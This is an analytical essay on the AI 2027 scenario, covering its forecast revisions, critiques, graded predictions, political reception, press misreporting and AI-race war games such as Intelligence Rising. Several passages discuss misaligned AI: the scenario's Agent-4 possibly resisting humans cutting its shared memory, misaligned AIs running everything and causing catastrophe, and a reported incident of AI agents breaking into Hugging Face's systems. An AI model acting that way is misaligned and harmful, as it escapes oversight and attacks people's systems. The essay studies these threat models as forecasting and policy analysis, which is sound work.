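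The original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, progress would be twice as fast. This ignores diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Lifland corrected the error in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of that month's changes. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second model. The second model's most likely year hardly changed, going from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028. The team later disclosed a coding bug that had made the second model's median about nine months too early.

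These exchanges are good evidence that forecasters could use the supplements to correct one another. The first corrections took only about a month, but the date in the story did not change.

The team also kept the superexponential assumption. Lifland told AXRP that in the original model they had just picked the 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable. In the later model he gives a 90% probability to some kind of superexponential growth, with a wide range of possible strengths. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and have the curve shoot up in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until people agree on a trend to extrapolate.

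### A century of research in a year

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the path from superhuman coder to superintelligence into three steps. It estimates how long each step would take if humans did all the research with no increase in the computing power used for training, and then how much AI would speed up each step.

| Step | Humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI during the step |
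|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

The steps would take humans more than a century in total, but the speed-ups compress that into about a year. At 25 times the speed, 19 years of work takes about nine months, or less if the speed-up grows. These estimates are extremely uncertain, and the 80% range for the human time in the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median date for superintelligence of April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. The story puts it in December 2027, four months before their median.

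The software engineer Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speed-ups require nearly every part of the research to get faster. Amdahl's law comes from computing. If a share *f* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*) times faster. Even if the rest takes no time, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ *f*.

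Doing a century of work in about five months means going roughly 250 times faster. That is possible only if less than 0.4% of the work (1 ÷ 250) stays at its original speed, which is about ten minutes in a 40-hour week. If 5% stays slow, the speed-up is at most 20-fold, and a century of work takes at least five years. Newman listed many tasks AI researchers do besides designing and running experiments, such as cleaning data, managing training runs and testing for safety, and thought some would surely be harder to automate than others.

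Kokotajlo and Lifland had partly anticipated this. They argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress even if each experiment took as long as before. Newman replied that this works only if one activity can make up for another, and that some bottlenecks don't allow that.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Newman had overlooked what the milestones mean. A superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, better than the best humans at the whole job, so people have no slow part left to do. Greenblatt drew a comparison with pure mathematics, saying that if someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times normal speed, he would expect the field to advance more than 1,000 times faster, however varied the work. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold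 up AI research. But he guessed that the best researchers get about ten times as much out of their computing power as the median researcher, and that a superhuman AI could extend that advantage much further.

Newman conceded that his argument mostly depended on a misunderstanding of the milestones, and asked the team to define them more clearly near the top. He had misunderstood them despite reading the supplements closely, so a casual reader would be unlikely to understand them correctly.

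Greenblatt's reply deals with the human bottleneck, but it makes the forecast depend more on the first step in the table. If a superhuman researcher must be able to do everything, building one may take longer than the four years of human work that Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed, which is roughly what Newman still doubted. The computing bottleneck also remains, though the story partly allows for it. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times because they have to wait for experiments.

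### The odds of a single path

Even someone who accepts all these premises shouldn't expect events to follow the story. A reader called Yitzi took up the team's invitation to write alternatives and imagined a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and mass protests, which together delay takeoff into the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen, but explained that if each shock has a 30% chance, a story about the most likely course of events should include none of them.

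But if the three shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one is about 66%. The path without shocks is still the best single choice, because any other particular combination, such as a crash with no war and no unrest, has at most a 15% chance. The most likely path can therefore be wrong about two times in three. The shocks may not be independent. A war over Taiwan could well cause a market crash, and the more the shocks tend to happen together, the lower the chance of at least one. Most shocks of this kind would delay AI, which is partly why the team's median years were later than their modal year.

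Lifland thinks the story probably has too few surprises. In his example, a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would be 63%, but a writer who always picks the more likely outcome for each month will never include one. He also saw a drawback to including such events, because critics could single one out as absurd.

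The odds of the whole story coming true also fall with every added step. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, all 20 will happen about 12% of the time. On average, though, 18 of them will happen, so a forecaster can get nearly every step right even when the full story doesn't come true.

Critics can misuse this arithmetic too. Many steps don't affect the conclusion, such as how many servers the thieves copy the model from, and several routes can lead to the same ending. Lifland believes that disaster is overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything, and that the bioweapon is just one way it could happen. He could be wrong, but the low odds of the bioweapon in particular don't count against him. To dispute the ending, critics have to dispute the premises that all the routes share, such as the AIs being misaligned and people trusting them anyway.

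Writing out a most likely path is still useful for finding problems that a vaguer forecast would hide. The team learned how hard it was to imagine a long slowdown only by trying to write one. The detail also let readers raise objections that they couldn't have raised against a general warning that AI might escape human control. For example, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which can read much of the company's network traffic, lets the humans cut off its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, and said he had considered it but left the story unchanged because there were several ways to explain Agent-4's behavior.

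Because the story gives dates, people can also bet on its predictions and check them against events. Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that no AI would reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events have been moving about 70–90% as fast as the story predicted. That figure covers events up to 2026, which the team predicted mostly from existing trends, so it offers only limited support for the story's predictions about 2027.

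Officials can best use the story to test plans, such as a plan for responding to the theft of an AI model. They would need other stories to test whether the same plan would work during a war over Taiwan, or with three American companies in the lead.

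## AI 2027: how different readers understood it

Forecasters worked with *AI 2027* in more detail than anyone else because its dated events gave them something to check. Officials mostly talked about the rivalry with China, and newspapers repeated the date. The story also raised an old worry from social science that a prediction can help cause what it predicts.

### Checking the predictions

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to argue with the scenario and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. They knew its detail made it easier to attack. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought working out specific possibilities was valuable even when each one was unlikely.

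Some readers preferred to bet. In a forum discussion of the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one offered to stake up to $10,000 against AGI coming soon, a hundred times what Diego Basch had wagered. Such bets are hard to arrange, because a forecaster who expects AGI to bring either catastrophe or limitless wealth has little use for money that arrives afterwards. The sceptic can pay first and collect a larger sum later if AGI hasn't come, but this is in effect a loan to the forecaster, and the reader admitted that a bank might offer a better one. A bet also doesn't show which assumption the two sides disagree about.

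*Checking in on AI-2027*, a review by an outside reader, found that everything the story had predicted for August 2025 had more or less happened by the end of September. It concluded that progress was about a month behind, but noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify. A one-month delay matters because the story had been out for only five months by the end of August. If five months of predicted progress take six, the events of December 2027 will happen in the summer of 2028.

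The team published its own check in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with reality and estimates how fast the world was moving relative to the story. The overall answer was about 65% of the predicted pace, with large differences between predictions:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
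| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding scores started at 72% and rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. The last row matters more for the plot, which depends on OpenBrain's lead. The team had published a prediction specific enough to check, and it recorded that the prediction was wrong.

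The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating, and got between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The team was grading its own work, but it chose a method that gave a lower score than either of these.

One particularly weak result was for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, on which the whole story depends. The team estimated that it had reached only about 17% of what the story predicted, mainly because they now thought AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. The measurements were poor. A controlled trial by METR found that early-2025 coding tools slowed experienced developers down, whereas Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that AI roughly doubled their coding speed.

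By August 2026 the team's estimate of the overall pace had risen to 70–90%. Part of the rise came from a change in the calculation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. It named public concern as the biggest error, since the share of Americans calling AI the country's most important problem had hardly changed. As far as the team could tell, the Chinese government had not pooled its companies' research either.

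A story written by repeatedly asking what would most likely happen next tends to move too quickly, even if each judgment is sound. Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each of which most likely takes two months but takes three on average, because some delays are long. If the writer gives each step its most likely length, the story will last 20 months. The average total is 30 months, and if the delays follow a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, the most likely total is 29. The team had other reasons for thinking 2027 a likely year, so this effect may explain only a little of the gap.

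Other forecasters made similar mistakes. The website AI Digest ran a survey that, according to Epoch AI, helps to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

### How the forecasts moved

The team forecasts several milestones, and much of the later confusion came from comparing a date for one with a date for another. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is so good at research as a whole that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive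 tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | AGI | Median about 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2035 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2035 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
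| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (whole team) |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 (range within the team) |

The AGI medians up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which covers forecasts back to 2018. Kokotajlo's forecast that year implied a median of roughly 2070, and by the end of 2022 his median was 2027, so it moved far more before he wrote the story than it has since. The forecasts moved later for most of 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder earlier by more than a year.

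The biggest jump came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update relied mainly on a new METR assessment, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the story. Nine months earlier, the speed-up of software research had been one of the story's least accurate predictions.

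Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the team's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues projected forward in several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, but this result deserves the least weight because only a small fraction of runs matched. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and asked readers to point out mistakes.

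The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thought a plan that fails if superintelligence takes longer is as bad as one that assumes there is plenty of time.

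Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, replied more sceptically in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), objecting that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with later forecasts doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because it may require data from fields where data are slow to collect. METR's report has no bearing on that disagreement. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects this step to happen quickly because the AI researcher would build its own successors.

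Tadepalli also doubted that AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as they believed. In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times in October 2026. He calculated that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

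Both conversions fit a rule that matching a speed-up of *s* takes *s*² times as many people, because extra researchers get in one another's way. A speed-up of 7 is then equivalent to having 49 times the staff, so a company with the AI could match its old output with about 2% of its people. A speed-up of 1.3 is equivalent to about 1.7 times the staff, so a company would need to keep roughly 60%. A different rule would change the percentages, but the gap between the two companies' answers would remain.

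He also cited Google DeepMind, which had recently caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic on public benchmarks. If the companies with the best internal AI were pulling away through faster research, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. The same evidence counts against the story's portrayal of a single company in the lead.

Forecasters used *AI 2027* much as biologists used the museum's maps. They filled in details, went back to the shared outline and told one another where it was wrong. They questioned nearly all of the scenario's technical premises.

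### Vice President Vance and the pause

In May 2025, after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview in Rome that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on" (Douthat, 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). He meant Kokotajlo, whose own conversation with Douthat had come out six days earlier as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

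Setting aside the most extreme scenarios, Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

The blogger SE Gyges took this as proof that readers had learned the wrong lesson from the story. In Gyges's view, the thriller plot about the arms race distracted them from the rest, so they came away with a warning about competition with China instead of unsafe AI. Gyges suspected that the rewriting for entertainment was partly to blame, and noticed that the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings while the American one has a chance of being safe. A reader could easily conclude that keeping AI safe and making sure America wins are the same thing.

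Another participant in the discussion thought this reading was uncharitable. They argued that American policymakers had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade and usually respond to any new technology by saying that America must lead. Given this, they thought that getting a vice president to discuss a pause without dismissing it was a considerable success for a single piece of writing. Gyges still disagreed, and answered that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose beating China.

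The reply is right about the order of events. Vance gave a speech on AI in Paris on 11 February 2025, seven weeks before the story appeared. According to Fortune (2025), he warned that too much regulation could prevent a new industrial revolution, and the United States did not join the more than 60 countries, including China, that signed a declaration on responsible AI. In a transcript, Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accuses hostile foreign adversaries of weaponising AI and promises to protect American systems. In the Rome interview, he also described the arms race before Douthat asked about a pause.

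Vance's fear also doesn't match either ending, because nobody ends up living under a Chinese government's AI, even when America slows down and China does not. The story's committee faces the same question he raised, with DeepCent two months behind, but he didn't mention what happens after the vote. He may have thought the slowdown ending relied too much on luck, or he may have remembered the dilemma better than the outcome.

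Specialists dispute the premise Vance relied on, that China would keep racing and could win. He spoke of the arms race as a fact, but he already believed in it, so he can't have unknowingly picked up the premise from the story. The story may have given him a more vivid reason to believe it. One answer of a few sentences can't show whether it also made him more willing to consider a pause.

### The Senate hearing

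Sixteen months later, on 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified at *Rogue AI* (2026), a hearing on attacks by AI agents held by a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the senators wanted to know how to respond.

Kokotajlo never named *AI 2027* in his opening talk, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), but he used many of its ideas. He described companies putting AI in charge of AI research while humans become something like a board of directors, relying on explanations written by the AI. He said that about a thousand agents had taken part in the attack and that automated research would involve groups hundreds of times larger. Such a group would be about as large as the story's 300,000 copies of Agent-4. He gave a 50% chance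 that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

The talk left out China. The race he described was between OpenAI and Anthropic, and both of his requests concerned American companies. He wanted much more openness, complaining that METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had just six days at the company to do it. He also wanted companies to move computing power away from automating research. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and he suggested about 10%.

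*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. This supports the view that rivalry with China would shape the American debate with or without AI 2027.

The chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in who should pay for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he called for new AI regulation and planned a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Holding a company liable for a break-in that has already happened doesn't require a senator to have a view on when AGI will arrive. The real incident gave the forecaster and the senators a better basis for discussion than a story about 2027 could have.

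The figure they heard was out of date within six weeks. By then, Kokotajlo and his colleagues were saying that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A senator who had written down "50% by the end of 2028" would have no reason to know this unless an aide followed the team's blog.

### The delayed doomsday

The press has confused the scenario's dates from the beginning. The *New York Times* headlined its interview with Kokotajlo "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", although he gave a date closer to 2028 in the interview. In January 2026, after the team published a new forecasting model, several newspapers and magazines reported that he had delayed his predicted date for the end of the world. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* said he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, but in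 the scenario people die in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage. Several articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several, including one in the *Washington Post*, compared the year the authors had once thought most likely with the new model's median date. Several attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's settings, which give later results.

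Comparing the modal year with median dates did the most damage. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of two to three years. Starting from the modal year of 2027 adds a year to that delay, and ending with Lifland's dates adds about four more, so a moderate change in Kokotajlo's forecast looked like a delay of about seven years.

The team accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison wrong but "tricky", because the team had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Kokotajlo had also been telling people for two years, as late as January 2025, that his median was 2027. He moved it to 2028 the following month, so a journalist who still had the old figure in mind was almost a year out of date. The team said that people other than journalists had been confused too, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings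 first.

Putting a caveat in a more visible place did not prevent the errors. The team added a note about its later medians to the story's introduction in November 2025, about two months before the mistaken articles appeared. The articles' writers may never have gone back to the introduction, since the news was about the model.

The correction did not stop the error from spreading. On 12 October 2026, Voss reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026) that Kokotajlo had moved his median AGI forecast in January from 2027 to 2034. Both years are wrong, and 2034 does not appear in the team's record of his AGI forecasts. By October his forecasts had been getting earlier for six months. Anyone who relied on the article would have relaxed four weeks before the team announced that a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027.

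Organisations that recommend the story have also changed its purpose. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, lists it as a foresight tool for planning and says it offers structured narratives rather than a single prediction. That is a sensible use for a personnel department, but the authors said their goal was predictive accuracy. SHRM has in effect turned a prediction into an exploration, the opposite of what headline writers usually do.

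A forecast date is a poor guide to most decisions a member of the public makes. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. She might think there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives while she is still studying, in which case she would regret going, but expect to be glad she went if it arrives later. To decide, she needs the probability that AGI arrives during those years, which a headline about 2027 or 2034 doesn't give her. A change in the median from 2028 to 2030 might not affect her decision.

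### Can the story cause the race?

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing. Critics who apply this idea to stories like *AI 2027* argue that a detailed story with dates makes a single future seem inevitable, so people stop considering others. They also argue that governments that expect a race will prepare for one, which gives their rivals a reason to do the same.

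The second charge depends on what each side believes about the other. Suppose that an American official scores the possible outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows down | 10 | 0 |
| America races | 6 | 4 |

If she thinks the chance that China will race is *p*, slowing down is worth 10 − 10*p* to her and racing is worth 6 − 2*p*. She will prefer to slow down only if *p* is below 50%. A story that raises her estimate from 40% to 60% therefore changes her decision, even though nothing in China has changed. A Chinese official with similar scores who sees the Americans preparing to race might then decide to race too.

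But *AI 2027* also warns that racing may produce an AI that nobody controls. If this persuades her to take three points off both scores for racing, she will slow down unless she thinks the chance that China races is above 87.5%. So the same story can lead her to race or to slow down, depending on whether she remembers the rivalry or the danger. Gyges's disagreement with the reply was really about which of these Vance had remembered.

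Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated the charge that their scenario was a recommendation. The introduction to AI 2027 describes the story as "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, they say that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to fulfil their own prophecy, but that they are emphatically not doing this and hope their story doesn't come true.

This is a good answer to readers who think the story covertly advocates a race. Gyges came close to that view, reading the story as a version of OpenAI's business plan and pointing out that in the slowdown ending, the government shuts down five rival American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. But Merton's point holds whatever the forecaster intends. The customer who passes on the rumour may sincerely hope that the bank survives, but the bank will still fail if enough people believe her.

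The criticism that AI 2027 presents its outcome as inevitable also has some merit. The story offers a choice only late in 2027, when the dangerous AI already exists, and both branches lead to superintelligence. Kokotajlo has said that the story depicts an incompetent government influenced by corporate lobbyists, not what a competent one would do. A reader who doesn't know this could take the government's passivity as a forecast of what any government would do. The prizes for alternative scenarios partly addressed this, though probably far fewer people have read the alternatives than the original. The team later wrote a scenario in which governments do much better.

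Until August 2026 the team had not made clear whether its forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, while some of the forecasters assumed that they did not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* resolved this by making all the forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so they no longer predict what will happen if governments act.

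Readers can easily miss that condition. The November update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown appears only in the text. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or something close to it in the same post, so they plainly don't regard the outcome as fixed. But most people who see a headline about the intelligence explosion won't see the condition, much as people came to cite RCP8.5 without the qualifier "without climate policy".

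There is little evidence so far that AI 2027 has made anyone race to develop AI. The Chinese government had apparently not launched the national effort that the story predicted for mid-2026, though the team admits that it has no special expertise on China. The American companies were closer together than in the story, but they were already competing for customers and investors. Before the story came out, the heads of three of them had also predicted AGI within five years. Vance already believed in an arms race when he read it, and measuring its effect on his views about a pause would have required asking him about one beforehand.

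## Role-playing an AI race: Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise

People who run an exercise can question their players before and after it more easily than writers of a published story can question their readers. They can also change a rule and see whether the players behave differently. Two teams have each run dozens of exercises about a race to build advanced AI. Academics in Britain and the United States developed a game called Intelligence Rising, and the AI Futures Project has its own exercise, which it used in writing AI 2027.

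### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began experimenting with the game in 2017 to explore how AI might develop and to make people more aware of catastrophic risks. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early versions, in which players chose their own roles and could try almost anything. The results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked, so the designers added more rules.

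Players usually form four teams of two or three, representing the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. A turn covers two years. Each team chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, such as a treaty or a blockade. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances in AI lead to which others. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can keep its policy actions or its research secret.

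Each team has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, and all the teams share a global stability score that starts at 7 out of 10. New AI products cause "concerns", such as disinformation, which reduce stability if nobody deals with them. The rules set out how each team can win and how everyone can lose.

Facilitators have a lot of power because they decide what each policy action achieves, sometimes with the help of dice, and narrate what happens next. They have differed over how to handle nationalising a company and how to judge whether an advanced AI is safe. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shorter version.

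### One turn

The following turn is invented, but the facilitators have reported similar moves. In the opening negotiation, the American government offers Alphabet favourable regulation in return for help with autonomous weapons, while the Chinese government and Tencent teams plan their moves together. Each team then commits to its actions without seeing the others'. The American government sets up a partnership with Alphabet and issues more visas to AI researchers. Alphabet pays for some safety research but puts most of its capacity into reaching the next level of the technology tree. China invests in chip factories and secretly sends hackers to steal Alphabet's research. Tencent recruits researchers and starts a secret project.

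The facilitator resolves all of this at once. China has more cyber power than Alphabet and the dice roll favors it, so the facilitator privately tells the Chinese players that they have the research. Alphabet's players hear only that their own project has succeeded. Their new system replaces many office workers, which nobody has prepared for, and global stability drops from 4 to 3.

An American election is due, as it is every second turn. The facilitator takes the unemployment into account, rolls the dice, and the other party wins. The American players must now play a president who may not want the partnership, and Alphabet's players are relying on a lead they have already lost.

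### Forty-three games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) covers 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. The findings come from three facilitators, all of whom had helped design the game. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, led a structured interview. He gave the facilitators their own notes to refresh their memories, and each separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour and changes in their own views. The three facilitators then grouped the answers.

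Players usually formed blocs along national lines. Those playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns together without being told to. American companies generally sided with their government too, but they expected something in return and more often acted without its knowledge. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and players who had neglected security often discovered the theft only near the end of the game.

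Teams playing companies talked a lot about safety but tended to neglect it once they were close to winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew and worried about AI safety. Some games included a pause at an earlier stage, which often prevented a catastrophe.

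Cooperation usually required governments to step in, through nationalisation, partnerships with companies or treaties. Few games produced agreements to slow down or to develop the final system jointly, and players often broke the ones they made. In quite a few games, the losing bloc attacked the leading one.

The facilitators acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. They designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and helped write the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they swapped lessons between games, so their recollections aren't independent. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and well off, and came from Europe and North America. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. The other groups included AI companies,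 think tanks and university courses, but the named types of client don't include governments.

### Which findings came from the rules?

Role-play can be a good way to predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real outcome much better than experts who only tried to imagine the other side's position. Those predictions could be checked against a real decision, but nobody yet knows what a president would do if a company were about to deploy radically transformative AI. Many players also had little idea what even today's technology executives care about.

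Without a real outcome, the next best check is to ask whether the players could have produced a different one under the same rules.

| Pattern | What the rules contributed | What players could still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | To regulate before problems appear |
| American elections disrupt agreements | Dice can replace the president every two turns | To keep the old agreements |
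| China nationalises companies more easily | American attempts have to pass extra checks | To try anyway |
| Blocs follow national lines | Each government usually has one company from its own country | To form alliances across borders |
| Theft is common | Secret actions, and a score for cyber power | To use their actions for something else |
| Nobody delays the final system | A way to win, and a game that is about to end | To wait |

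The result about governments is the one most clearly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. The game also allows only two policy actions per turn, or one a year. A company can advance its research without using any, but a government may need one for every regulation. Still, the players could have acted earlier than they did, and the facilitators thought many of them ran out of ideas. Since 2023 some games have included a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI. Comparing games with and without it might show whether a lack of ideas was the problem, but the study left out the games that had it.

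The findings about particular countries are weaker still. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to end badly, and that China was usually more consistent than America and took safety at least as seriously. But the rules gave America regular elections, and the study lists no similar source of upheaval for China. The players were mostly Western and less comfortable playing Chinese roles, and even the Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. These patterns may therefore reflect the players' views of Republicans and the Chinese government.

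This matters because the facilitators themselves became more willing to accept China winning the race, particularly if a treaty protected the autonomy of Western countries. Part of their reasoning is that losing under such a treaty would clearly be better than a global catastrophe, which is true regardless of the game. But their claim that a Chinese victory would be relatively safe depends on the game, and policymakers shouldn't rely on it.

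We can learn a little more from the blocs, because the players formed them without instructions. But the usual line-up has one company per country, which makes a national alliance the obvious choice. The 2020 version had eight roles, including the heads of the companies' AI labs, and Avin and colleagues saw several kinds of stable alliance, including some between governments and some between lab heads. They had played only a few games with that version, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that the blocs depend partly on which roles are in the game.

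The refusal to delay is the most interesting result, because players had a real choice and all chose the same way. But the game's fixed end may have influenced them. Suppose a team scores 10 points for safe transformative AI and nothing otherwise, and its system has a 50% chance of being safe. Deploying now is worth 5 points on average. If waiting a turn would raise that chance to 80%, with a 30% risk that a rival wins first, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6 points, so the team should wait. On the last turn, waiting is worth nothing, so the team should deploy. Several teams often reached the top of the technology tree on that turn. Executives at a real company have no last turn, and unlike the players, they would die in a catastrophe.

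Victory conditions can't explain all of the racing, because the designers added them only with the online version. Before that, Avin and colleagues had found that players in almost every game kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had caused trouble. The tendency is more credible because it appeared under two sets of rules, although the same people designed both and wanted competition in both.

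Some bad outcomes follow from simple arithmetic. If two teams deploy transformative AI, each rolls separately for safety, and the world does badly if either fails. If each has an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time. Similarly, when the facilitator secretly asks four teams whether they will comply with a treaty, and each has an 80% chance of saying yes, there is a 59% chance that at least one will cheat. Both rules may model real dangers fairly, but the designers knew about these dangers before anyone played.

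The designers could test how much the rules matter by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could randomly assign groups either to games with a known last turn or to games that might continue, then count how many teams wait. The 43 games weren't set up for this, and their main purpose was to teach.

### Whether players changed their minds

The facilitators believe that the game can change players' beliefs considerably, making a drastic transformation by AI seem possible and showing how good intentions can fail. These are impressions from talking to players during and just after games, and players may feel differently a month later.

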